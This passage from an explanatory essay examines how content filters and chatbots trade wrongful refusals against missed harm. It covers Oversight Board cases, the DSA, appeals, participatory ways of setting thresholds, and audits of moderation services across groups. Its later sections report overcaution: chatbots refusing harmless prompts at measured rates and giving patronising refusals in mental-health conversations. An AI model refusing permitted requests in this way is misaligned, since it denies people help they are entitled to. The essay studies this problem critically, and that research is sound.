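The Board has been just as willing to find that Meta missed harmful content. In *Post in Polish Targeting Trans People* (2024), it overturned Meta's decision to leave up a picture of curtains in the colours of the transgender flag, with a caption about curtains that hang themselves. Eleven users had reported the post 12 times, but Meta's automated systems sent only two of the reports to human reviewers, who left the post up. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the Board ordered the removal of a deepfake that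 contained hate speech against refugees.

In these cases the Board judged each post by its meaning in context. The drag performer used a slur without attacking anyone, while the Polish post attacked trans people without using a slur. A stricter threshold on a slur detector would have helped with neither post, and a more lenient one would have helped only the performer.

In 2024 the Board also advised Meta to end its near-total ban on using "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", for people Meta had designated as dangerous. The word has several meanings, and the Board found the ban disproportionate. It recommended removing such posts only if they also contained signs of violence or broke another rule.

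The Board can influence Meta's system as well as individual posts, but its general recommendations don't bind the company. Meta had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, and says it has committed to implementing 80% of them or exploring whether it can. In April 2025 the Board criticised Meta for hastily announcing its January changes and called on it to assess their effects on human rights, including the rights of LGBTQ people.

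### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) turns parts of the proportionality approach into law. Platforms must enforce their own rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard for users' fundamental rights. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks they pose to rights such as human dignity, free expression and non-discrimination. The Act doesn't rank these rights or set a maximum error rate, so a platform could defend a strict or a lenient threshold by showing that it was proportionate.

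The Act also requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and the largest platforms must break these down by official EU language. Such figures could show that a filter works worse in Maltese than in German, but not that it has a problem with one community's dialect of German. Millions of people in the EU speak Arabic or Turkish, but these aren't official EU languages, so the figures wouldn't show problems with them either. A single accuracy figure can also hide which of the two errors is more common.

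A platform that removes a post must usually give the user a reason. The user then has at least six months to complain, free of charge, and the platform can't decide the complaint by automation alone. People who reported a post can also challenge a decision to leave it up. Both the person who posted and the person who reported can then go to a certified independent body, though its decision doesn't bind the platform. These appeal rights cover content on online platforms, so they offer little to someone when a chatbot refuses their private request.

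### What appeals repair

An appeal can restore a message only if the writer bothers to file one and persuades the reviewer. Suppose that at the middle threshold, a fifth of B's wrongly blocked writers appeal and 80% of them succeed. Of the 150 harmless messages the filter blocks each day, appeals restore 24, and 126 stay blocked.

If everyone appealed and won, the gap in lost messages would close, but B's members would still do more unpaid work. They would have to appeal 15 times for every 100 harmless messages they wrote, compared with four times for A's members. Some people would also have to reveal private information to appeal. A writer defending a reclaimed slur may have to tell a stranger that they are gay, which can be dangerous in some countries.

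A post may also be restored too late. On October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, at the height of a national day of action. The account was down for about 90 minutes, according to Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that ordinary users can often appeal a wrongful ban only through more AI. By contrast, when Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to treat two presidential candidates equally, Meta told the court that people would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours.

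Wallace reports that by June 2026 large language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests. Meta says the models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. If that holds for every community, the change could spare many people an appeal, but results could improve on average while getting worse for some communities.

Missed harm also creates work for its targets. Since January 2025, Meta has relied more on people to find and report the abuse aimed at them. The company recently made it easier for EU users to flag illegal content, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta streamlines reporting options for EU users*. Each report now takes less effort, but somebody still has to read the abuse before reporting it.

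Appeals do more good when an operator uses them to correct the system. If several people win appeals over the same reclaimed word, the operator can restore similar posts without waiting for each writer to complain. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that regulators should concentrate on system-wide decisions like this one, because correcting individual errors isn't enough.

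Complaints are a poor measure of errors. Meta reported that fewer users appealed in early 2025 and that it restored less content. Both could happen because it made fewer mistakes or because it removed less. People who have given up on appealing don't appear in the figures. To find their wrongly removed posts, an operator would have to check a random sample of its decisions, including those on posts that nobody appealed or reported.

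## The case for letting affected people decide

An appeal lets someone contest one refusal after the operator has chosen the threshold. Some people think those who suffer the errors should choose the threshold themselves, or at least decide how much weight to give wrongful refusals relative to wrongly allowed requests. They argue that the people affected have a right to decide and know things about the errors that the operator may not.

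One argument about who has the authority to decide is that people are entitled to a say in decisions that affect them, which political theorists call the all-affected principle. An operator that blocks ten harmless messages from community B to stop one attack on B is accepting one loss to B to prevent another. Even if the operator correctly guesses what B's members would choose, they can object that the choice was theirs to make.

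The argument from knowledge is that B's members know more about the harm the errors cause. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), the philosopher John Dewey compared a citizen to someone wearing a shoe, who knows where it pinches even if the shoemaker knows better how to fix it. Someone in B may know which coded phrases frighten people most, or how many friends stopped posting after a filter blocked them.

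A good survey of B's members would be enough under the argument from knowledge, because it would give the operator the information needed to set the threshold. It wouldn't be enough under the argument from authority, because the operator would still make the decision. The arguments also lead to different conclusions if B's members misjudge the harm, perhaps because they have grown used to abuse. Only the argument from authority would then support following their choice.

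### How B's ratio changes B's best threshold

In the invented example, the strict threshold is better for B than the middle one only if the cost ratio c is above 10. Moving B from the middle threshold to the lenient one restores 110 harmless messages a day and lets through 20 more attacks, which helps B if c is below 5.5. B's best threshold is therefore lenient when c is below 5.5, middle when it is between 5.5 and 10, and strict above that. The table gives B's daily cost at three ratios:

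| B's cost ratio (c) | Strict | Middle | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 345 | 240 | 190 |
| 8 | 420 | 390 | 440 |
| 20 | 600 | 750 | 1,040 |

Giving B extra weight does not prevent an operator from misjudging the ratio B's members would choose. If the operator assumed 20 but B's members would choose 3, the strict threshold would do them 345 units of harm a day by their own estimate, while the lenient one would do 190. The opposite mistake is worse, because the lenient threshold would then do them 1,040 units of harm a day instead of 600.

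B's ratio can determine B's threshold only if B has its own threshold. When everyone shares one, A's members bear errors too, so by the same argument they should have a say. At c = 20, A does best with the middle threshold and B with the strict one. If A has more members, a vote of all users would probably choose the middle threshold. Letting affected people decide is easier where a community runs its own space, as the editors of each language edition of Wikipedia do.

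### Asking people to compare errors

Few people can say how many blocked harmless messages are as bad as one missed attack. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) proposes inferring this ratio from people's choices between pairs of systems, a method called metric elicitation. A researcher could ask B's members whether they would prefer a filter that blocks 300 harmless messages and misses 15 attacks, or one that blocks 150 and misses 30. Anyone who prefers the stricter filter considers one missed attack worse than 10 blocked messages. Asking the others to compare the middle and lenient thresholds would show whether their ratio is above 5.5.

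With a continuous score there are far more possible thresholds, so the researcher has to search for the best one:

1. Take the whole range of cut-offs from 0 to 1 and mark five evenly spaced points on it, including both ends.
2. Show the person how many correct decisions and errors the system makes at each pair of neighbouring points, and ask which they prefer. This takes four questions.
3. Keep the half of the range around the point they like best.
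4. Repeat until the range is narrow enough, and take its midpoint as the person's threshold.

If the person has a fixed cost ratio, their preference rises towards a single best cut-off and falls beyond it, so each round can safely discard half the range. Five rounds, or 20 questions, narrow the range to about 0.03. A best cut-off of t then implies a cost ratio of (1 − t)/t, as in the formula for minimising total harm. Hiranandani and colleagues proved that no method based on such comparisons needs far fewer questions, and that theirs tolerates some inconsistent answers.

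*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) reported the first practical test. Ten people compared versions of a model that predicted whether a breast tumour was malignant. The researchers used these comparisons to work out the ratio at which each person weighed missed cancers against false alarms, then asked 15 more questions to check it. The ratio predicted at least 87% of the answers for nine of the ten people and 73% for the other. Everyone thought a missed cancer was worse than a false alarm, but nobody could say with full confidence how much worse, and they found it easier to compare systems.

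The thresholds that Ali and colleagues found imply that the ten people considered a missed cancer between about 1.8 and 31 times as bad as a false alarm. Six of them had ratios between 6 and 7. These figures don't cover abuse, but with a similar spread among B's members, whoever chose the averaging method could determine the result. The mean of the ten ratios is about 10.5, which favours the strict threshold for B. The median is about 6.6, which favours the middle one. The mean of the ten thresholds is about 0.155, which implies a ratio just under 5.5 and so favours the lenient one.

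Voting avoids averaging the ratios. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues used it in WeBuildAI (2019), a method they developed with a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organisations receive donated food. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff compared pairs of possible recipients, and the researchers fitted a model of each person's preferences. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, then choose whichever version represented them better. For each donation, everyone's model ranked the possible recipients, and a Borda count, which awards points by rank, combined the rankings. The researchers reported that the method improved both the distribution of food and the fairness of the process.

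B's members could rank thresholds in the same way. If a first choice earned two points and a second choice one, ten members with the ratios from the cancer study would give the middle threshold 16 points, the lenient one 10 and the strict one 4. The operator would still have to decide who votes and whether every vote counts equally.

Metric elicitation also assumes that a person's ratio stays the same. If Waldron is right that visible hatred does cumulative damage, the answers B's members give would hold only for the level of abuse they had in mind.

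The cost ratio should affect the choice of model as well as the threshold. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models used as content moderators, compares the models' expected costs at different cost ratios and shares of harmful content. Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest expected cost in most conditions. OLMo-2-7B did better when at most 5% of the content was harmful, and Gemma-2-9B did better only when harmful content was common and missing it carried a high cost. If B's members can change the threshold but not the model, they may be adjusting a model that is poorly suited to their cost ratio.

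### How Wikipedia's editors set thresholds

Volunteers on Wikipedia already choose thresholds for software that judges other people's edits. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019) describes a service that estimates the probability that an edit is damaging. Volunteers can build these scores into their own tools and find a threshold by telling the service what they want to achieve. People who patrol new edits by hand might ask to review as few as possible while still catching at least 75% of the damaging ones. In one example, this gave a threshold of about 0.3, which meant patrollers could skip 88% of edits.

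Only about a fifth of the edits flagged at that cut-off were damaging, too few for software to undo them all automatically. A volunteer writing a bot to undo edits might instead require at least 90% of flagged edits to be damaging, and catch as many damaging edits as possible within that limit. *Keeping Community in the Loop* (2020), based on interviews with 16 people connected with ORES, found that editors accepted more false flags when a person would check them. It recommends giving the people with a stake in a system the authority to set its thresholds.

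Editors on Spanish Wikipedia used that authority over a system already in use. A volunteer had written PatruBOT, which undid any new edit whose ORES score exceeded a cut-off. Confused editors complained, and members of the community audited the bot's decisions on a wiki page. They agreed that it made too many mistakes, and an administrator blocked its account. A successor, SeroBOT, took over in 2018 with a higher cut-off. Halfaker and Geiger note that the editors didn't need an advanced understanding of machine learning, or any help from the ORES team, to do this.

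Editors have also helped the ORES team make its models better at separating good edits from damaging ones, which can reduce both kinds of error. On Italian Wikipedia, volunteers collected false positives and sorted them by theme. Within hours they noticed that ORES was penalising corrections to the verb "ha" ("has"), because the developers had put "ha" on a list of informal words as laughter. The team removed it and the model improved. Other users reported that ORES was biased against anonymous editors. When the team rescored a set of edits as if they were all anonymous, one type of model flagged nearly every edit as damaging, while another still distinguished good edits from bad ones.

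The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, has since built community control into its own tool for undoing vandalism. *Automoderator as an Example of Community-Driven Development* (Lo and Walton, 2024) reports that a language edition gets the tool only on request, and that its administrators can adjust it or switch it off at any time. Before the launch, volunteers could use a spreadsheet to compare their judgements of edits with the tool's. The checklist in *Enable AutoModerator on tr.wiki* (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2024), an entry on the Foundation's public task tracker, begins with community consensus and includes a page for users to report false positives.

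Chris Albon, who worked at the Foundation, recalls that Turkish Wikipedia's threshold was about 0.985. If the scores are calibrated, this treats one wrongly undone edit as about 66 times as bad as one missed piece of vandalism. That ratio can be reasonable because human patrollers can still undo vandalism the tool misses. A chatbot operator has no similar way to correct a miss once a user has read a harmful answer, so it shouldn't copy the number.

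Editors of Ukrainian Wikipedia switched Automoderator off after reviewing its false positive rate, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Announce multilingual revert risk model for Automoderator at wikis already using Automoderator*. The same page describes an update, planned for November 2025 and then postponed, that would let administrators using a newer model set any threshold from 0.85 to 1. Even the lowest setting would imply that wrongly undoing an edit is nearly six times as bad as missing a bad one, so the Foundation would still decide the range communities could choose from. A separate proposal on Phabricator would apply one set of Automoderator settings to several Wikipedias, with a threshold starting at 0.985.

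Wikipedia's editors do have real power, but the threshold doesn't affect them all equally. Patrollers gain most from a low threshold because it catches more vandalism, while newcomers are more likely to lose good edits and less likely to know where the discussion is. Of the seven editors interviewed for *Keeping Community in the Loop*, only one had made fewer than 1,000 edits. Lo and Walton concede that the people who answer requests for feedback select themselves and may not represent their community.

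### Writing rules and labelling examples

Other participatory methods let people influence what a system treats as harmful but leave the threshold to somebody else. In jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, people have this influence through their ratings. The researchers trained a model on comments that thousands of people had rated for toxicity, to predict how each of them would rate a new comment. An operator then specifies the make-up of a jury, such as how many members should be women or Black. The system picks matching people from the data, predicts their ratings and combines them into a verdict.

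When Gordon and colleagues asked practitioners to compose juries, they chose diverse ones, which changed 14% of the verdicts. A jury drawn from B could stop a filter from treating B's reclaimed slurs as abuse. But each juror is a prediction based on a person's earlier ratings, and that person never sees the cases in which the system uses the prediction. The operator chooses the jury, which matters a good deal if members of a community disagree, and decides how toxic a comment must be before the filter blocks it.

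In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans how a chatbot should behave, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own. The researchers selected statements that had support across groups with different opinions, turned them into a constitution, or set of rules, and trained a model on it. Saffron Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that this model was less biased on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and performed about as well on language and maths tests.

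Anthropic later used a principle about disability from the exercise in Claude 3's constitution. But nobody asked the participants how many false refusals they would accept to prevent one harmful answer. The sample also suits questions that concern everyone better than questions that mostly concern B. A community that makes up 1% of the population would have had about ten members among the 1,000 participants, and a statement that mattered only to them might not have won wide support.

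Professionals can write more specialised rules. Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *PolicyPad*, observed 19 workshops over 15 weeks in which OpenAI and outside researchers asked nine mental health experts to draft rules for chatbots. The experts had no model that followed their draft rules, so they couldn't see whether a rule worked or had side effects. Feng and colleagues then built PolicyPad, an editor in which a small group drafts rules together and immediately tests them on sample conversations.

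In a trial with 22 experts in mental health or law, 51.9% of the rules that groups wrote with PolicyPad were new compared with published policies, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. With a simpler editor, the figure was 18.2%. Many of the new rules specified when a chatbot should send someone to a human professional. Novelty is a limited measure, though, and experts from other groups rated the two sets of rules about equally on importance and on how much they agreed with them. Participants also rarely challenged one another, so the fact that a group kept a rule is weak evidence that everyone supported it.

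Suppose one of these groups wrote that a chatbot must refer anyone at immediate risk of suicide to a person. The chatbot would still have to estimate the risk, and somebody would have to decide how much risk should trigger a referral. The experts could set this threshold too, if the developer showed them how many people the chatbot would wrongly turn away, and how many people at risk it would miss, at each level. They would still be speaking for their clients, whom the errors affect.

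### What users and clinicians say a refusal costs

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States about chatbot refusals in mental health conversations. The respondents were 32 people who used chatbots for support and 21 mental health professionals. The researchers then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the surveyed users had experienced refusals themselves.

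Participants rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average was 3.64 for users and 4.07 for professionals, a small gap given how widely the answers varied. Across both groups, participants rated the long-term effects of refusals (4.07) more favourably than the short-term ones (3.49). One user was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later thought it had done the right thing. Asking people about a refusal an hour afterwards may therefore give a different estimate of how bad wrongful refusals are, compared with wrongful answers, than asking them a month later.

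In the interviews, users described problems that a count of false refusals would miss. One user told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, and it replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt patronised and began to wonder who was watching the conversation. A disabled user said that advice to take a walk outside could cause more distress. She also worried that calling a crisis line could bring the police to someone's door, so a referral that looks safe to a developer carried a risk for her.

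The professionals worried more about what might happen if the chatbot answered. They generally supported referring people to human care, because nobody can predict how a distressed person will interpret a chatbot's reply. But one thought that simply giving out a crisis number could make people feel the AI was "hanging up on them". The professionals' caution partly reflects knowledge that users may lack, since clinicians see more cases that go badly. Researchers who asked only users would probably underestimate the damage from missed harms, because people who have died or are too ill to take part can't describe it.

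Tang and colleagues didn't ask anyone how bad a wrongful refusal is compared with a harmful answer. They took many of the example refusals from online reports, which are mostly negative, and the participants were volunteers. The study is therefore better evidence of how refusals can affect people than of how often they do.

Much of what the participants wanted had little to do with the threshold. They suggested that chatbots ask what someone means before refusing, avoid implying that the user has done something wrong, and offer help the person can use. Changes like these would make each false refusal less bad. If a false refusal became half as bad, it would take twice as many to equal one missed harm, and the same person might accept a stricter threshold. An operator that improves its refusals should therefore ask people again how many false refusals they consider as bad as one missed harm.

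### Personal and community settings

An operator could also let each person choose a threshold. This works best for filtering what people read. If one member of B would rather miss some friendly posts than read abuse, and another would rather see everything, personal filters give both what they want without a vote.

Writers get less from this arrangement. Suppose half of the platform's readers in each group chose the strict threshold and half chose the lenient one. On average, the filter would then hide a harmless message by a member of B from 17% of its potential readers, compared with 5.5% for a member of A. The operator would have removed nothing, yet B's writers would lose more of their audience because the filter wrongly flags their harmless messages more often. Personal filters also don't stop other people from reading lies about B or calls to attack its members.

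Communities can choose settings together. On Reddit, the volunteers who run each forum write rules for its automated filter, so a forum for gay men can allow a reclaimed slur that other forums block. These volunteers usually understand their community's language much better than a distant company does. But a forum whose members despise gay men can also set its filter to allow abuse. Its members may all be happy with the rules, but the people they harass elsewhere had no say in them.

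*Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that lets users of AI agents select constitutions that express their values, such as veganism or Jewish dietary law. Users can set how strictly the agent follows each constitution on a scale from 1 to 5, and can share constitutions or adapt other people's. A separate program checks the agent's plans against these choices before the agent acts.

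A dial of this kind suits a user who wants a recipe without meat, but a user who wants a hundred insulting messages about B would lower the setting. Watson and colleagues therefore add a minimum set of ethical rules that apply whatever the user selects. This protects third parties but brings back the original question, because the developers choose those rules, and the hardest disputes about B concern the requests the rules have to cover.

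### Consultation, labour and power

In *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which a company consults people to make a system look legitimate. They point out that AI already depends on a lot of unacknowledged participation, as when people label pictures to prove to a website that they are human. This gives them no influence over the system, so participation alone can't make a threshold fair.

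Abeba Birhane and colleagues similarly warn in *Power to the People?* (2022) that companies can co-opt participation for their own ends. They contrast this with Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that collected recordings from Māori speakers to build speech technology and kept control of the data. The speakers' community could then decide who used the recordings and for what.

In 2009, Facebook promised to treat user votes on policy changes as binding if at least 30% of users took part. In December 2012, about 670,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed a set of changes that included abolishing the votes. Turnout was below 0.1% of Facebook's roughly one billion users, so the company went ahead with the changes. The researchers who asked Facebook users to rank abusive posts in 2019 also had no power to bind the company, and it rejected the retuning they proposed.

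A defender can reply that these failures are a reason to give people more power, not to stop asking them. An operator could publish a range of thresholds that it considers lawful and safe, and promise to adopt whichever one B's members choose within it. If it later departed from their choice, it would have to explain why in public. This would give B less than full control, but the operator could no longer ask for B's opinion and quietly ignore it. The promise would give B little power if the range were so narrow that every choice had much the same effect.

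Participation also takes time, often from people who already have extra work because of the errors. Hanlin Li and colleagues estimated in 2022 that Reddit's volunteer moderators do at least 466 hours of unpaid work a day, worth about $3.4 million a year. Platforms could pay participants, as researchers already do. Feng and colleagues paid each expert $150 for a 90-minute session, and Tang and colleagues paid $60 for an interview of up to an hour. Twenty questions about pairs of filters would take less time than either. A large platform could therefore set a threshold cheaply with a paid random sample of B's members, though it would have to repeat the exercise as the filter and the abuse changed.

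But payment doesn't make a decision binding. Spanish Wikipedia's editors got a higher threshold because one of their administrators could block the bot. B's members can't block a commercial platform's filter, so they depend on the company's promise, on regulators, or on enough of them leaving for the company to notice.

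## Do both errors fall on the same groups?

Group B suffers more of both errors than group A, but B is a made-up example, and real groups may not resemble it. If a filter's only fault is that it is too suspicious of a group, or too lenient, the group suffers more of one error, and a separate threshold can help. A group that suffers more of both needs a filter that better distinguishes its harmful messages from its harmless ones.

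A study that measures only one type of error can't distinguish these cases. Distinguishing them requires a joint audit, which tests a system on both harmful and harmless text about the same groups.

### Five commercial filters

Hartmann and colleagues ran such an audit between March and August 2024, sending more than five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective. The texts came from four public collections that label each text as hateful or harmless. The abuse in Civil Comments and HateXplain is mostly explicit. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen contain mostly implicit abuse, which expresses contempt without slurs or open insults. One ToxiGen text, for example, ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin.

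The table compares the services on HateXplain's short posts and on SBIC:

| Service | False refusal rate, HateXplain | Missed harm rate, HateXplain | False refusal rate, SBIC | Missed harm rate, SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44.2% | 20.0% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 76.8% | 4.0% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 61.2% | 10.3% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 41.1% | 8.9% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 42.3% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

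Every service made more false refusals on HateXplain and missed more abuse on SBIC. An audit using only one of these collections would have found mainly one problem.

Some of the errors come from a badly placed threshold. On ToxiGen, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of harmless texts but missed 75.4% of hateful ones. Its scores ranked the texts much better than these error rates suggest, with an AUC of 0.829. If the hateful and harmless scores formed two bell curves of equal width, a lower threshold could have brought both error rates to about 25%. Microsoft's service had an AUC of 0.670 on the same texts, so under the same assumption, no threshold could bring both of its error rates below about 38%.

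Lowering Perspective's cut-off would also flag more harmless posts, and the service already flagged 42.3% of those in HateXplain. Harmless texts are far more common on a real platform than in these collections. If they outnumbered hateful ones fifty to one, the change would add about 24 false refusals for every missed harm it prevented. An operator minimising total harm would make the change only if the cost ratio c was above 24.

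### Differences between groups

To compare groups, Hartmann and colleagues mixed texts about each group with an equal number of random texts from the whole collection and calculated the AUC of the mixture. These are the results on ToxiGen for three of the eight groups:

| Service | Women | LGBTQIA+ people | Disabled people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
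| Microsoft | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| OpenAI | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Perspective | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

For texts about LGBTQIA+ people, Microsoft's scores were no better than chance at separating hateful texts from harmless ones. The measure used here falls when the scores of a group's hateful and harmless texts overlap, but also when all of the group's scores are too high or too low. A low figure therefore shows that a service handles a group badly, but not whether it wrongly flags harmless texts or misses hateful ones.

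From the error rates, Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services tend to flag harmless content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, and often miss abuse aimed at disabled, Asian, Latino and LGBTQIA+ people. Only LGBTQIA+ people appear in both lists.

Disabled people also suffered both errors, but mostly from different services. Most services missed much of the abuse aimed at disabled people, while Google's flagged almost all the harmless ToxiGen texts about them. Someone who used a single platform might therefore encounter only one of these errors. Google's service also erred mostly in one direction on texts about Jewish people, flagging 385 of 400. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 harmless texts and missed at most 15 hateful ones. Raising the threshold is not an obvious remedy, because the scores ranked these texts poorly, with an AUC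 of 0.49, which is about chance.

### How identity words cause both errors

Hartmann and colleagues tested how the services respond to group names by taking about 35,000 sentences that named a minority group and replacing only that name with a majority group's. A fair filter should give both versions the same score. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score in every service, and "gay" raised it most, by an average of 0.24 on a scale from zero to one. Words for Latino people usually scored lower than "white", which fits the finding that services miss abuse aimed at Latino people. Too few of the sentences were about disability to support a conclusion.

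A filter that relies on identity words can make both errors about the same group. It gives a high score to a harmless post that contains "gay" and a low score to an attack that avoids the word. Both errors affected the gay man whose post about his family was blocked while a stranger's insult stayed up. Explicit attacks that name the group are easier to catch, so an audit that used only those would understate how many attacks the filter misses.

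The researchers also read a sample of the services' mistakes, 928 false refusals and 1,086 missed harms. Common false refusals included neutral or descriptive statements about a group and counter-speech, in which someone argues against abuse and often repeats part of it. A smaller number involved dialect or reclaimed slurs. Many missed harms were implicit, and some referred to their target by an unusual name. Positive words such as "lucky" and "health" lowered the scores of some hateful texts.

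The sample suggests that the published error rates are somewhat too high. Depending on the service, the readers thought that 2% to 13% of the supposed false refusals were hateful, and that 7% to 12% of the supposed missed harms were not hateful. They were unsure about many others.

AutoMod, a filter on the live-streaming platform Twitch, has the same weakness. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, set up private channels and sent more than 107,000 comments through it. At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged only 22% of the hateful comments, and on two collections of implicit abuse it flagged 6.8%. When the researchers added slurs to hateful messages it had missed, it removed every message. AutoMod also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless examples that used sensitive words to teach or encourage people.

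That last figure doesn't apply to ordinary chat, because the researchers chose examples likely to confuse the filter. But Twitch streamers can't solve the problem by choosing a stricter setting, since AutoMod was already at its strictest. Shukla and colleagues found that AutoMod caught only 12.3% of the hateful comments about race, ethnicity and religion. In some collections, it missed 98% of the abuse aimed at people with mental disabilities.

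Majority groups can face false refusals too. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) divided each group's false refusal rate by the rate for the whole collection. At the middle threshold in the invented example, this ratio would be about 2.9 for B and 0.8 for A. Across five moderation services, the researchers found false refusal rates above the overall rate for seven of nine groups, including men and white people. The exceptions were straight people and Christians. The services tended to flag content about disability as self-harm and content about non-Christian religions as hateful or violent.

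Proebsting and colleagues chose to measure only false refusals, so their results can't show whether the same groups also suffer more missed harm. The results do suggest that mentioning almost any identity can raise a text's score, so false refusals alone are weak evidence that a filter treats a minority worse than the majority.

These audits also group texts by whom they are about, but writers are the ones who lose their posts. A harmless text about Jewish people may come from a Jewish writer or from anyone else, so the figures measure how filters treat a subject and are only indirect evidence of how they treat a community's own speech.

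### Accounts of racism

Research on posts about experiences of racism is more relevant to that question. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) compares posts that commit a microaggression with posts that describe experiencing one. A microaggression is a subtle or even unintentional slight, such as telling someone she is "too pretty for a Black girl". Earlier research and news reports had found that platforms often removed Black users' posts about experiencing racism while leaving the slights themselves online. If both happen, the same person can be insulted and then have their post complaining about it removed.

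Gunturi and colleagues studied why slights and accounts of racism are hard to tell apart. They collected 2,000 slights and 1,264 accounts from Reddit and Tumblr, and asked Black participants to help check the labels. Both kinds of post mention criminality, appearance and sport, and both divide people into "us" and "them". An account may even repeat the worst words of the original insult, so a filter that relies on those words could score the account higher than the insult.

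The two kinds of post differ more in how they are written. The slights were often questions about why Black people do something, or used crime statistics to make a stereotype look factual. The accounts more often used the past tense and described a workplace, a friend or a shop. A language model the researchers trained on these posts told the two apart with 95.4% accuracy.

That result is promising, but the test was easier than real moderation. The researchers searched for slights with phrases such as "black people" and for accounts with phrases such as "As a black woman", so the model may have learned partly from the search terms. The test also included no ordinary posts. The study didn't test any platform's filter, so its evidence that platforms make both errors comes from the earlier work it cites.

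### False refusals and harmful answers in chatbots

Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open models for both errors, using prompts from four public collections. Other language models classified each answer as a refusal, a safe answer or a harmful one. The study counted a missed harm when a chatbot gave a harmful answer to a toxic prompt. A chatbot that disputes a hateful statement makes no error by this measure, but a filter that lets the same statement through does make one, so low missed harm rates in chatbots are not evidence that they recognise abuse better than filters.

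The two error rates had almost no correlation across the models (r = −0.032). Models that refused more harmless prompts were not reliably safer:

| Model | False refusal rate | Missed harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

These figures come from OR-Bench, a set of prompts, most of which look dangerous but are harmless. Airavata, a model from India, had much higher rates of both errors than Qwen, so a different threshold alone can't explain the gap. With only 21 models, though, a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible. The correlation also only compares different models, and making a single model refuse more often can still reduce one error while increasing the other. Nor does it show whether both errors affect the same community.

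Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of benign prompts about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latino people, compared with 8.61% of benign prompts in the whole ToxiGen collection. Its missed harm rate was also higher for prompts about Jewish people, at 0.19% against an average of 0.11%. Higher rates of both errors would fit the pattern of group B, but the difference in missed harm is tiny. If about half of the prompts about Jewish people were toxic, as in the whole collection, it amounts to roughly eight extra harmful answers to nearly 10,000 toxic prompts.

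The choice of judge made a much larger difference than that. One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's overall missed harm rate at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. They disagreed mostly about answers that combined a warning with some help. Their estimates of false refusals were almost identical, at 8.61% and 8.71%. The evidence that Llama refuses too many harmless prompts about Jewish people is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it also protects them less.

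Weak protection for disabled people is a problem in particular systems rather than in chatbots generally. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that models generally protect disabled people less than racial and religious groups, but their figures show a clear gap only in Airavata. It gave harmful answers to 8.99% of toxic prompts about mental disability, compared with 4.22% overall. Its figure for physical disability was slightly below average. DeepSeek-R1-7B had its lowest missed harm rate for prompts about mental disability and its highest for prompts about Jewish people.

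### When models protect minorities more

Another study found that chatbots often refuse toxic requests about minorities more readily than the same requests about majorities. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) wrote 800 templates for harmful requests, such as one asking for a dialogue about why members of a given group make bad employees. They filled in each template with the names of 41 groups and sent the resulting requests to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Only the group's name changed within each template, so differences in refusal were unlikely to come from other differences in the requests.

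Among religious groups, all three models most often refused requests about Jews and Muslims. Mexicans were among the three nationalities with the highest refusal rates, while the models complied more readily with requests about Americans, Canadians and French people. Gemini and Llama refused requests about transgender people more often than requests about men or women, but GPT-4o showed no statistically significant difference by gender. Among sexual orientations, all three models complied most often with requests about heterosexual people.

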